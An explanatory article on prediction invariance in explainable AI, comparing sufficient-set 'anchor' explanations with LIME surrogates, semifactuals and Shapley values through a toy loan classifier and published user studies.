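# Prediction invariance as an explanation: finding what a classifier's output does not depend on

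## What does it mean to explain a prediction by what does not matter to it?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as labelling a photograph "zebra" or "horse". Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. A neural network stores what it learns as a very large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers why it classified a particular photograph as a zebra. Explainable AI tries to supply the reason afterwards. Many of its methods produce an attribution, which is a number for each part of the input that represents its contribution to the output. LIME, for example, does this by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Prediction invariance instead looks for a part of the input that determines the output by itself, so that the prediction would stay the same even if everything else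 changed.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin named this idea "prediction invariance" in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) and illustrated it with a photograph of a zebra. They divided the photograph into superpixels, which are small regions of similar neighbouring pixels, then kept some of them and covered the rest with random images. Inception V3, a neural network for image classification, still returned "zebra" about 95% of the time. They pointed out that the pattern in the kept regions requires neither four legs nor even a head, so it is very different from the patterns people use. They acknowledged that the resulting pictures look nothing like real ones, but preferred random images to grey or dark patches because they thought random content makes the explanation more robust.

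The superpixels in this experiment are features. A feature is any piece of the input that can be varied separately, such as a word in a review or a patient's age. Removing a feature means withholding its value from the model by blanking it, replacing it or letting it take any allowed value. Most classifiers cannot accept an input with missing features, so removal is nearly always simulated. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods simulate removal, but in different ways. Some put in a neutral value such as zero, others average over values drawn from a distribution, and a few train a separate model for each subset of features.

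With these terms the central definition is short. A sufficient set consists of features of one input whose values keep the prediction the same whatever happens to the rest. In symbols, let x be the input, f the classifier and S a set of features. Then S is sufficient if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible input z.

Whether a prediction holds "whatever happens to the rest" depends on how one removes the rest. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency. In baseline sufficiency, fixed values replace the other features. In robust sufficiency, those features may take any value in an allowed range. In probabilistic sufficiency, the kind in the zebra result, they vary at random and the prediction must stay the same most of the time.

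In prediction invariance, a trained model's output stays constant, and the explanation identifies what keeps it constant. "Invariance" has other uses in machine learning. Some researchers ask whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) includes a condition of this kind in its reliability metric. Others train models to rely only on relations that hold across several environments, such as hospitals with different scanners.

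### A lender with two grounds for approval

Suppose a lender uses a classifier with three yes-or-no features: a high income, no past default, and an address in postcode P. The classifier approves an application if the income is high and there is no past default, or if the address is in postcode P. An applicant who has all three features gets her loan and wants to know why.

The obvious experiment is to change one feature at a time. If the applicant had a low income or a past default, she would still get the loan because of her postcode. If she lived elsewhere, her income and clean record would be enough. No single change affects the prediction, so this test finds none of the features important, even though they are the only ones the classifier uses.

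To get a sensible answer, one has to test sets of features. Three features have eight subsets, and five of these are sufficient for her approval: {postcode}, {income, no default}, {income, postcode}, {no default, postcode} and all three together. Some of these contain unnecessary features. In {income, postcode}, for example, the income is unnecessary because the postcode is sufficient by itself. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient, and only {postcode} and {income, no default} are minimal.

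The smallest sufficient set, here {postcode}, is the minimum. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses this same formula, x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) with all three inputs at 1, to distinguish minimum sets from minimal ones. Every minimum set is minimal, but {income, no default} is minimal without being the minimum. A method that guarantees only minimality may return either set, and a customer or regulator who sees {income, no default} will see two ordinary credit criteria and learn nothing about the role of the postcode.

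A prediction can have many more than two minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when more than half of its n yes-or-no features are present, and an input has all of them. Any bare majority of the features is then a minimal sufficient set, and Bassan and colleagues show that the number of such sets grows roughly as 2ⁿ/√n. With 21 features, there are already 352,716. Giving just one of these sets explains the prediction correctly but very incompletely.

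Sufficiency also differs from necessity. A necessary feature belongs to every sufficient set of a prediction. The applicant's two minimal sets have no feature in common, so her approval has no necessary feature. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, prove that a feature is necessary exactly when fixing all the other features does not guarantee the prediction, which accounts for the failed experiment. If some sufficient set leaves the feature out, then the set of all other features is sufficient too, because fixing more values cannot undo a guarantee. Conversely, if all the other features together are sufficient, one can trim them to a minimal sufficient set that does not contain the feature, so the feature is not necessary.

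So removing one feature at a time, with every allowed value tried, is a valid test of necessity but not of importance. It gives a full answer for a second applicant, who has a high income and no past default but lives outside postcode P. The only minimal sufficient set for his approval is {income, no default}, and both features are necessary because changing either one gets him refused. A third applicant has a low income, a past default and an address outside P. Her refusal has two minimal sufficient sets, {low income, address outside P} and {past default, address outside P}, so the address is necessary and the other two features are not. The classifier is the same in all three cases, but which features are sufficient or necessary depends on the prediction.

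This kind of redundancy also occurs in neural networks. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network with two inputs whose output stops rising once their sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 does not change the output, and the gradient (the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in an input) is also zero. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) creates the same situation in images by optimising two visual features until either one alone produces the same output as both. Removing one feature while the other is present credits neither, although a fair attribution, according to the paper, should credit both equally.

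For the first applicant to be refused, both grounds for approval would have to fail at once, which means changing her postcode together with either her income or her default record. A contrastive set is a set of features whose change can alter the prediction, and the minimal ones here are {income, postcode} and {no default, postcode}. Each shares at least one feature with every minimal sufficient set, because a change that left a sufficient set untouched would also leave the approval in place. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) credits Ignatiev and colleagues with the general form of this duality, which lets one compute either family of minimal sets from the other. That paper uses "necessary" for a different kind of set, one whose removal brings the average output back to about what it would be with no features known.

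### Precision and coverage

With three yes-or-no features anyone can go through all the combinations by hand. A photograph allows nothing of the kind. For some models a verifier, a program that reasons about the classifier itself, can prove sufficiency, but the more common course is to draw altered copies of the input and count. The rule by which one draws them is the perturbation distribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, the fuller version of their earlier proposal, define an anchor as an if-then rule, true of the input, under which the prediction stays the same with high probability; in their examples they require at least 0.95. Two quantities describe such a rule:

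precision = the share of perturbed inputs satisfying the rule that receive the original prediction

coverage = the share of all inputs drawn from the perturbation distribution to which the rule applies

Suppose the lender's three features are independent and each is equally likely to be present or absent, so that all eight combinations are equally likely. The classifier approves all four combinations with postcode P. Of the other four, it approves only the one with a high income and no past default. It therefore approves five of the eight, so the empty rule, which sets no conditions, already has a precision of 0.625.

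| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.625 | 1 |
| income | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| no default | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| postcode | 1 | 0.5 |
| income, no default | 1 | 0.25 |
| income, postcode | 1 | 0.25 |
| all three | 1 | 0.125 |

The last row shows why precision alone is a poor goal. A rule that lists the whole input is always perfectly precise, but the applicant can learn nothing from it about anyone else. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues therefore asked for the shortest rule that is precise enough, and in 2018 for the one with the largest coverage. On these numbers the postcode rule meets both criteria, but the two can favor different rules. If only one in ten of the drawn applicants lived in postcode P, the postcode rule would cover 0.1 of them and {income, no default} would still cover 0.25. The larger set would then have the larger coverage, while the postcode rule would still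 be the shortest that is precise enough.

A rule's precision can also depend more on the perturbation distribution than on the rule itself. Suppose 96% of the drawn copies have postcode P. The empty rule then has a precision of 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.97, which exceeds the threshold of 0.95, so "approve, whatever the application looks like" counts as an anchor. The empty set is still not sufficient, because the classifier refuses some applicants, even though they are rare in the sample.

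Adding a feature to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, but adding a condition to a rule can lower its precision. Bassan and colleagues note this lack of regularity for probabilistic explanations of single predictions in general. For an approved applicant with a high income, a past default and an address in postcode P, the empty rule has a precision of 0.625. The rule "has a past default" has a precision of only 0.5, because the postcode alone determines the prediction for people with a past default. A search that adds conditions one by one is therefore not guaranteed to raise precision at every step.

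All these figures assume independent features, but real features are seldom independent. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, argue that the usual definitions suit only independent features, and that ignoring constraints between features can produce many redundant explanations. Suppose everyone in postcode P has a high income, and the classifier refuses an applicant with a low income, a clean record and an address outside P. The standard definition gives the explanation {low income, address outside P}. But nobody with a low income lives in P, so the low income alone is enough. Their remedy starts from an explanation's coverage, by which they mean the set of instances it explains.

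### "Even if" explanations

In everyday speech, people express the same idea with "even if". Someone who forgot an umbrella and got wet may think that they would have got wet even if they had brought it. This is a semifactual, in which the imagined circumstances differ from the real ones but the outcome is the same. If they think instead that they would have stayed dry with the umbrella, that is a counterfactual. *Semifactual "even if" thinking* (McCloy and Byrne, 2002) compared how the two kinds of thought affect people's judgements. Participants read about an Olympic runner who takes one of two legal painkillers, suffers side effects and narrowly misses a medal. Some learned that the other drug had no side effects, some that it had the same ones, and a baseline group learned nothing about it. "If only" thoughts led people to judge an event more causally related to the outcome and increased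 reactions such as regret. "Even if" thoughts reduced both.

Explainable AI researchers took up semifactuals late. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, identified 62 core papers on them across AI, philosophy and psychology, and cite another survey that counts 350 on counterfactual explanation in AI alone. Their standard example is a customer who is told they would still have been refused even with double the stated income. In their account, an explanation is more convincing when it cites a larger change that leaves the outcome the same. They describe a 2004 system that already worked this way, justifying the discharge of a patient with a moderate temperature by citing a past patient who went home with a much higher one.

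Bassan and colleagues observe that semifactuals and sufficient sets coincide if the alternative input keeps the values in the set and its distance from the original is measured by the number of features changed. In practice, though, a semifactual usually presents a single alternative, often with one feature altered, whereas a sufficient set covers every alternative that keeps the set's values. Statements about joint changes lie between the two. For example, *Even-if Explanations* (2024) describes a job applicant who would be hired even if the job were both remote and part-time.

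The lender could tell the first applicant that she would have been approved even with a low income, even with a past default, and even at another address. Each statement is true, but together they suggest that she could hardly have failed, when in fact the classifier would refuse her if all three changed at once. If McCloy and Byrne's finding carries over to loan decisions, each statement would also lower her estimate of how much the feature it mentions mattered, and she would end up discounting all the real reasons for her approval.

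An "even if" explanation is better when it also names the feature that keeps the outcome the same, as Aryal and Keane (2026) propose in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*. In their example, Mark borrows $20,000 with a credit score of 550. He would still have been approved for $65,000, and the explanation adds that this is because his credit score is fair. At $70,000 he would have been refused. They showed 15 people 32 loan scenarios, each with a bare "even if" explanation and a version that named the supporting feature, and asked which was more useful to the customer. Participants chose the longer version 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% for refused ones. In a second study, also with 15 people, participants chose between bare "even if" explanations and preferred those with a larger change and stronger support from the unnamed feature by similar margins.

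These are very small samples, and it is not surprising that people preferred the sentence with more information. Neither study tested the harder standard that Ribeiro and colleagues set in 2018, which is whether a person can correctly predict the model's behaviour on new cases. The method also doesn't guarantee that the supporting feature is enough to determine the decision. It picks that feature because its attribution rises as the loan amount grows, and a feature can gain influence without being sufficient. For the first applicant, the complete sentence would be that she'd have been approved even with a low income and a past default, because she lives in postcode P.

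## How does this differ from fitting a local surrogate such as LIME?

A sufficient set lists features without showing how much each one contributes. A local surrogate, a simple model of the classifier around one input, shows this through its coefficients. The best-known local surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the same year they proposed prediction invariance.

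Anchors and LIME both treat the classifier as a black box, sending it altered inputs and reading only the outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes both as local surrogates, with LIME using a linear model and Anchors using a rule. LIME's linear model approximates how the output changes around the input, while the Anchors rule defines a region in which the output hardly changes.

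### How LIME works

LIME first represents the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or the superpixels of a photograph. Each part is either present (1) or absent (0), so the original input is a list of ones. The method then has four steps.

1. Draw altered copies of the input, choosing at random how many parts to keep and then which ones. In a photograph, grey patches replace the missing superpixels.
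2. Ask the classifier for the probability of the class in question on every copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight according to its distance D from the original x. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), so a copy close to the original counts for nearly 1 and a distant one for almost nothing. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model g to these outputs. LIME selects at most K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of less useful features to zero, and then finds the coefficients of the selected features by least squares.

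The fit minimises the weighted squared error, the sum over all copies of exp(−D²/σ²) × (f(z) − g(z))². With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree random forest on a laptop in under three seconds, and one from the Inception image network in about ten minutes.

They also pointed out two limits. First, some behaviour can't be expressed in terms of the chosen parts. For example, if a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels will reveal that. Second, the classifier may be so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no linear model describes it faithfully. For the second limit, they suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing that figure to the user.

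### The lender as a weighted sum

The toy lender approves anyone in postcode P, and anyone with both a high income and no past default. A linear surrogate fitted to all eight combinations of these features, with equal weights, is

0.75 × postcode + 0.25 × income + 0.25 × no default.

Each coefficient is the difference between two approval rates. Everyone in postcode P gets a loan, compared with one in four people elsewhere, so the coefficient for postcode is 0.75. Three in four people with a high income get a loan, compared with two in four of the rest, so the coefficient for income is 0.25.

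For an applicant with a high income, a clean record and an address outside P, the surrogate outputs 0.5, but the classifier approves him with certainty. For an applicant with the same income and record but an address in P, the surrogate outputs 1.25, which isn't a possible probability. The surrogate still accounts for 73% of the variance in the lender's decisions, so it is a fair summary of those decisions overall, even though it is wrong about the first applicant.

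The sum loses the AND and the OR. A high income always adds 0.25, but it changes the decision only for applicants outside P with a clean record. Approving every score above 0.4 reproduces all eight decisions here, but the coefficients alone don't reveal that cutoff. For some other classifiers, no cutoff works. If a lender approved people with exactly one of two features and refused everyone else, the best linear fit would give both features a coefficient of zero.

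It has gained a ranking, which puts the postcode first because the postcode has the largest effect on the lender's decisions overall. The rule {income, no default} leaves the postcode out.

So far the copies have had equal weights, and the surrogate is therefore the same for every applicant. LIME's distance weights make it local. When D² counts the number of changed features, the exponential formula multiplies a copy's weight by a fixed factor for each change. For the same applicant, different factors give very different explanations:

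| Weight factor per changed feature | Postcode | Income | No default | Surrogate's output for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no distance weighting) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 1/9 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the neighbourhood narrows, the surrogate becomes correct about the applicant himself, but the ranking of the features reverses. In the last row, the surrogate is equivalent to changing one feature at a time, so it gives full weight to his two necessary features and none to the postcode. It also has the same weakness as that method, since every coefficient shrinks to zero for the applicant who has all three features. A wide surrogate measures average effects instead. Neither a narrow nor a wide surrogate identifies a sufficient set, and someone who sees only one row of this table can't tell what width produced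 it.

### Where does the explanation apply?

People want to use an explanation of one prediction to anticipate others. Suppose an observer applies the full formula for the last row of the table, income + no default − 1, to a woman in postcode P with a low income and no past default. The formula gives 0, which suggests a refusal, but the lender approves her. An observer with the rule "high income and no past default" would avoid this mistake because he would see that it doesn't apply to her and make no prediction.

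The main argument for anchors over linear explanations is that an anchor is a rule that covers exactly the inputs that satisfy its conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that even when a linear explanation is locally faithful, it is hard to know what the local region is. The explanation's faithfulness may also vary within that region.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's standard illustration is the sentence "This is not bad", which a neural network classified as positive. LIME's explanation gives both "not" and "bad" positive weights. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), they note that only the two words together are responsible for the prediction. A linear model has no term for a combination, so it has to divide the weight between them. A reader who concludes that "not" is a positive word will misjudge a sentence in which "not good" leads to a negative prediction.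 The anchors are {not, bad} for positive and {not, good} for negative. In their 2018 paper, they argue that if a sentence contains "not" without "bad" or "good", the reader knows that there isn't enough information to predict the output.

They also object that linear explanations require mental arithmetic, because the reader has to add up the weights. They add that even where the classifier is close to linear nearby, people may judge distance differently from the algorithm and so apply the explanation to an input that is too far away.

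### Simulated users

Whether this matters in practice depends on how people use explanations, but the first tests involved no people. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees (here 400), on two tabular datasets. One was Adult, which contains census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The other contained hospital records used to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days, readmitted later or not readmitted. They computed explanations for one part of the data and applied them to another. An anchor applied wherever its conditions held. A LIME explanation has no conditions, so they applied it to every case within a chosen distance and varied that distance.

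The anchors were more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. LIME did especially badly on the hospital data, which has more features and where distance is a poorer guide. The authors acknowledged that these conditions favored anchors, because both classifiers behave simply over much of the data. Just two anchors covered 65% of the Adult data and 81% of the hospital data.

In a larger 2018 experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained three models on each of three datasets: Adult, one on whether released prisoners were rearrested, and one on loans from the Lending Club website. The models were logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network. Their simulated anchor user predicted the model's output only where an anchor applied, while a "naive" LIME user applied the linear explanation to every test case. Across the nine combinations of dataset and model, the anchor user's precision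 ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and the naive LIME user's from 65.7% to 81.0%.

The naive LIME user always gave an answer, whereas a single anchor applied on average to between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test cases. To make the comparison fairer, a second simulated LIME user answered only when the linear model's probability was above a threshold, tuned so that precision matched that of the anchors. LIME then had the larger coverage in five of the nine combinations and anchors in four. With logistic regression, LIME covered 21.6% of cases on Adult and anchors 10.7%, while on the loan data LIME covered 12.2% and anchors 28.6%.

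Neither method clearly won on coverage, but only because LIME's thresholds were tuned on the test set itself, an advantage no real user would have. The right threshold varied from 67% to 91%. The experiment shows that a linear explanation contains about as much usable information as an anchor if one knows when to trust it, but the explanation alone doesn't show when that is. The low coverage of individual anchors is less of a problem if users see several. On the rearrest data, a single anchor for the boosted trees covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten chosen to cover as many cases as possible reached about half.

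### Do people predict the model better?

In the same paper, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course tried to predict models' outputs. On Adult and the rearrest data, each student first saw ten predictions without explanations, then guessed the model's output on ten new cases. They guessed again after seeing one explanation, and once more after a second. Each student had LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. Students were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Perceived coverage is the share of cases a student answered, and precision is the share of those answers that were right.

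| Data | Explanations seen | Precision (%) | Perceived coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Adult | one LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 |
| Adult | one anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 |
| Adult | two LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 |
| Adult | two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 |
| Rearrest | none | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 |
| Rearrest | one LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
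| Rearrest | one anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Rearrest | two LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 |
| Rearrest | two anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 |

The students also predicted the answers of a system that responds to questions about images. With one anchor, their precision was 93.0% on the first image and 98.9% on the second. With one LIME explanation, it was 57.5% and 76.3%. The LIME result on the first image was worse than the 61.5% they achieved with no explanation. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

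The results generally favour anchors on precision and speed. But after two explanations on Adult, the LIME group was slightly more precise and answered more often, although it took more than three times as long. Multiplying precision by coverage gives the rough share of all cases that students predicted correctly, which was about 71% with two LIME explanations and 54% with two anchors. Students in both groups were confidently wrong on about 8% of cases. On the rearrest data, the shares of correct predictions were much closer (46% with LIME and 43% with anchors), but students were wrong on 17% of all cases with LIME and only 2% with anchors.

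By this measure, students made more correct predictions with LIME in every comparison, including those on images. Anchors mostly helped them recognize when not to make a prediction. Which method is preferable depends on how harmful a confident mistake would be. The groups were small, with about 13 students for each method on each dataset.

Letting participants answer "I don't know" favours narrow explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed this option when measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Half the model outputs in the sample were correct and half were incorrect, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true label. In the first test, participants predicted the model's output on new inputs, which were separate from the explained examples. In the second, counterfactual test, they saw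 an input with its prediction and had to say what the model would do with an edited version. Everyone took each test first without explanations and then with them, so that any improvement should come from the explanations.

Thirty-two undergraduates gave over 2,100 responses on Adult and on short movie reviews. On Adult, average accuracy was 70.7% without explanations. LIME raised it by 11.3 percentage points, and anchors raised it by 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant. On movie reviews, neither method made a noticeable difference (1.0 point for LIME and 1.7 for anchors). Only LIME on Adult showed a clear benefit, but this doesn't show that LIME is better than anchors there. The 95% confidence intervals extend almost nine points in each direction, so either method could be better.

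One of the failures Hase and Bansal describe shows what a sufficient condition leaves out. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", along with some other changes, and the prediction turned negative. The anchor did not indicate that this would happen, because it describes only what happens while "bittersweet" is present. LIME gave small weights to five words, three of which had changed, but those weights did not indicate that the prediction would reverse either. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people had seen explanations. Hase and Bansal concluded that better methods would need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones.

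They also asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. This is a reason to discount the students' preference for anchors in the 2018 study, and any other evaluation that relies on asking people which explanation they like.

In a larger comparison, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed seven loan decisions to 438 people, most of them not experts, and varied the display across six groups. Comprehension was highest with LIME, at 41.2 points, and lowest with anchors, at 23.0. The score added up correct answers to three questions about each decision: whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed the model toward yes or no. The last two questions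 are about attribution. An anchor has no weights to compare and omits any feature that the rule doesn't need, so a low score was close to inevitable. The LIME group also did better on the first question, perhaps because its display included a bar chart of the model's probabilities. None of the three questions asked people to predict the model's output on an applicant whose explanation they had not seen, the task anchors were designed for.

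The study's findings on bias are harder to dismiss. The lending model favoured men, and people shown the LIME display perceived more bias than those shown anchors (14.2 points against 11.9) and reported less trust in the model (50.2 against 53.9). Across all six displays, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, mainly because they noticed the bias. The average differences between LIME and anchors are small, but they fit the toy lender example, where a correct rule can leave out the postcode.

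Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, instead tested whether explanations help people make good decisions. Their 288 participants approved or refused eight loans, some without AI and others with a model's advice alone or with one of four kinds of explanation, including anchors. The model was wrong on three of the eight. Explanations that scored individual features did not improve accuracy compared with the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations, which show changes that would reverse the model's decision, did improve it, even though participants found them harder to understand. A person can predict a model perfectly and still follow its bad advice, so this study can't settle the dispute about simulatability. It does suggest that describing what would change the outcome has practical value that a sufficient condition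 lacks.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) still describes the evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed. It distinguishes whether an explanation reflects the model correctly from whether people understand the model better because of it, and both are necessary. An anchor's precision concerns only the first. Researchers have also begun to substitute language models for human participants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal's two-phase design with both people and language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations. If they do, their score measures how well they can guess the answer from the input, so it can't replace a study with people.

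### Near a decision boundary

Ribeiro and colleagues themselves think LIME may be preferable when a prediction is close to the decision boundary. Almost any change to the input will then reverse the prediction, so a sufficient condition has to fix nearly every feature. The anchor becomes a long list of conditions that applies to almost nobody else. Their example from the Adult data has nine conditions. Readers learn little from such a list except that the input is near the boundary.

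A linear surrogate is more useful near the decision boundary, because its coefficients show which changes push the output toward the boundary and how strongly. In the loan example, someone who has only just qualified would learn whether a lower income or a missed payment poses the greater risk. An anchor would show only that the guarantee depends on both income and payment history. Coverage is still a concern, since a reader may apply the surrogate's coefficients to people for whom they are wrong.

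### Making the weights invariant instead

LIME is known to be sensitive to its settings, as the lender's table shows. Randomly sampling the copies adds to the problem, and two very similar inputs can get drastically different explanations. To address this, *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduced a surrogate called LINEX. It takes the principle of training models to rely on relations that hold across several environments and applies it to the neighbourhood of a single input.

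LINEX makes perturbed copies of the input, much as LIME does, then resamples them to form two or more sets, called environments. Each environment has its own vector of feature weights, and the explanation is the sum of these vectors. LINEX adjusts each environment's weights in turn so that the sum fits that environment's copies as well as possible, but no single weight may exceed a cap γ in size. Suppose there are two environments, and the best weight for some feature is positive in one and negative in the other. Each adjustment then works against the previous one until the two weights reach +γ and −γ, so the feature's weight in the explanation is zero.

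The result of this procedure is proven for two environments with independent features, as long as the limit on the total size of the weights is loose enough. If the environments' own best weights for a feature have opposite signs, the feature gets zero. If the signs agree, it gets the smaller of the two weights. Best weights of 0.8 and 0.3 therefore give 0.3, where averaging would give 0.55, and weights of 0.8 and −0.3 give zero, where averaging would give 0.25.

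In experiments on five datasets of tables, images and text, LINEX was significantly better than its competitors in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in 5. The advantage was mostly in stability. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring examples was 0.044 with LINEX and 0.319 with LIME. Fidelity to the classifier was mixed. When LINEX and a LIME variant both used realistic altered copies of clothing images, the error of the linear model was 0.100 for LINEX and 0.001 for the LIME variant. Experts at a financial institution also judged LINEX's explanations of its fraud detector, and found that they made sense in 913 of 1,000 cases, especially in the signs of the weights.

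The invariance in LINEX's name refers to a feature's influence on the output staying constant, which is almost the opposite of prediction invariance. Changing a feature with a large, stable weight reliably moves the output, whereas changing the features outside a sufficient set doesn't change the prediction. LINEX makes linear explanations more consistent, but it doesn't identify which features are sufficient for the prediction.

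### Can an irrelevant feature get the highest score?

Shapley values, which the popular SHAP tools compute, also give each feature a number. We start with none of the applicant's features known, reveal them one at a time, and record how much the model's average output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

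Shapley values can be larger in absolute value for an irrelevant feature than for relevant ones, if we call a feature relevant to a prediction when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Take again the applicant outside postcode P with a high income and a clean record, and let all eight combinations be equally likely. His income and his record each get 0.292, and his address gets −0.208, although the address belongs to no minimal sufficient set for his approval. Now suppose the lender also requires a steady job from anyone outside P, and he has one. The three relevant features get 0.234 each and the address gets −0.266. People commonly rank features by absolute value, which would put the address first.

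A defender of Shapley values can reply that this number is correct. Living outside P lowers the average chance of approval, so its score should be negative. He was approved in spite of his address, and a method that lists only sufficient features would leave this out. On this view, the two kinds of explanation are for separate questions, and the mistake is to read a large score as a sign that the prediction depends on the feature.

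This answer is convincing for the lender but not for every case. Take a classifier with numbered classes and two yes-or-no features. It outputs class 1 whenever the first feature is present. Otherwise, it outputs class 0 if the second feature is present and class 4 if it is not. For an input with both features, the first is sufficient by itself and the second is irrelevant. Yet the second gets a Shapley value of −0.5, while the first gets 0, which is misleading because the first is the only feature that determines the prediction.

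The problem in this example comes from averaging class numbers, which are only labels. Recording a 1 when an altered copy receives the original prediction and a 0 otherwise makes the average equal to the precision of the features revealed so far. The first feature then correctly gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. But this change doesn't fix the lender example, where the outputs were already 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the address still gets the largest score.

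A more thorough repair is to change what the Shapley formula measures, by giving a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not, then calculating each feature's average contribution to that value. An irrelevant feature then always gets zero, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient, while a relevant feature always gets a positive score. For the applicant with the steady job, the address gets 0 and the other three features get a third each. For the original lender's first applicant, who has both grounds for approval, the postcode gets 0.67 and her income and clean record get 0.17 each, so the scores reflect both of her minimal sufficient sets and rank the features within them. This method can require a lot of computation, because one has to know which sets are sufficient and the number of sets doubles with every feature.

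## How does the Anchors algorithm find its rule?

A photograph divided into 50 superpixels has 2⁵⁰ possible rules, about a million billion, and finding the precision of any of them requires running the classifier on altered copies of the photograph. An algorithm that finds anchors therefore has to choose which rules to try and how many copies to test for each.

### Shortest rule or widest rule

Ribeiro and colleagues called their 2016 version of the method aLIME, short for Anchor Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. If |c| is the number of conditions in a rule c, the objective is

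minimise |c| subject to precision(c) ≥ 1 − ε,

and they set ε to 0.05. They used length as a stand-in for the effort of reading a rule. Longer rules also tend to cover fewer inputs.

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced length with coverage and wrote the uncertainty of sampling into the objective:

maximise coverage(A) subject to P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. Both settings allow for 5%, but of different things. With τ at 0.95, a rule may fail on up to 5% of the altered copies that satisfy it, however many copies one draws. The δ is about bad luck. A rule's true precision is a fixed number, but the algorithm sees only a random sample, and δ limits the chance that an unrepresentative sample lets a worse rule through. Drawing more copies protects against bad luck but does nothing about the exceptions that τ permits.

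### From a greedy search to a beam search

aLIME builds its rule greedily. It starts with the empty rule, tries adding each condition that is true of the input, keeps the condition that gives the highest precision, and repeats this until the rule is precise enough. To compare conditions it uses Hoeffding bounds, which limit how far an average over n samples is likely to lie from the true value. Sampling continues until one condition beats all the others with high probability.

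Ribeiro and colleagues later pointed out two weaknesses of greedy search. It carries only one rule forward, so it can't undo a poor early choice. It also stops at the first rule that is precise enough, even if another has much larger coverage. Their 2018 algorithm instead uses beam search, which carries the best B rules from each round to the next, with B = 10 in their experiments. For a photograph with 50 superpixels, the second round extends each of the ten rules with one of 49 possible conditions, which gives at most 490 candidates. The search is still approximate, because it misses a good rule if all the shorter rules that lead to it drop out of the top ten.

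### Finding the best candidates with few samples

Running the classifier takes most of the computing time, so drawing the same number of copies for every candidate rule would be wasteful. A rule that fails on half of its first 20 copies needs no further testing, whereas two rules that both hold about 95% of the time take many more to tell apart. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who wants to find the best-paying of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and playing it means drawing a copy that satisfies the rule and running the classifier on it. The reward is 1 if the classifier repeats its original prediction and 0 if it doesn't, so the average reward is the rule's precision.

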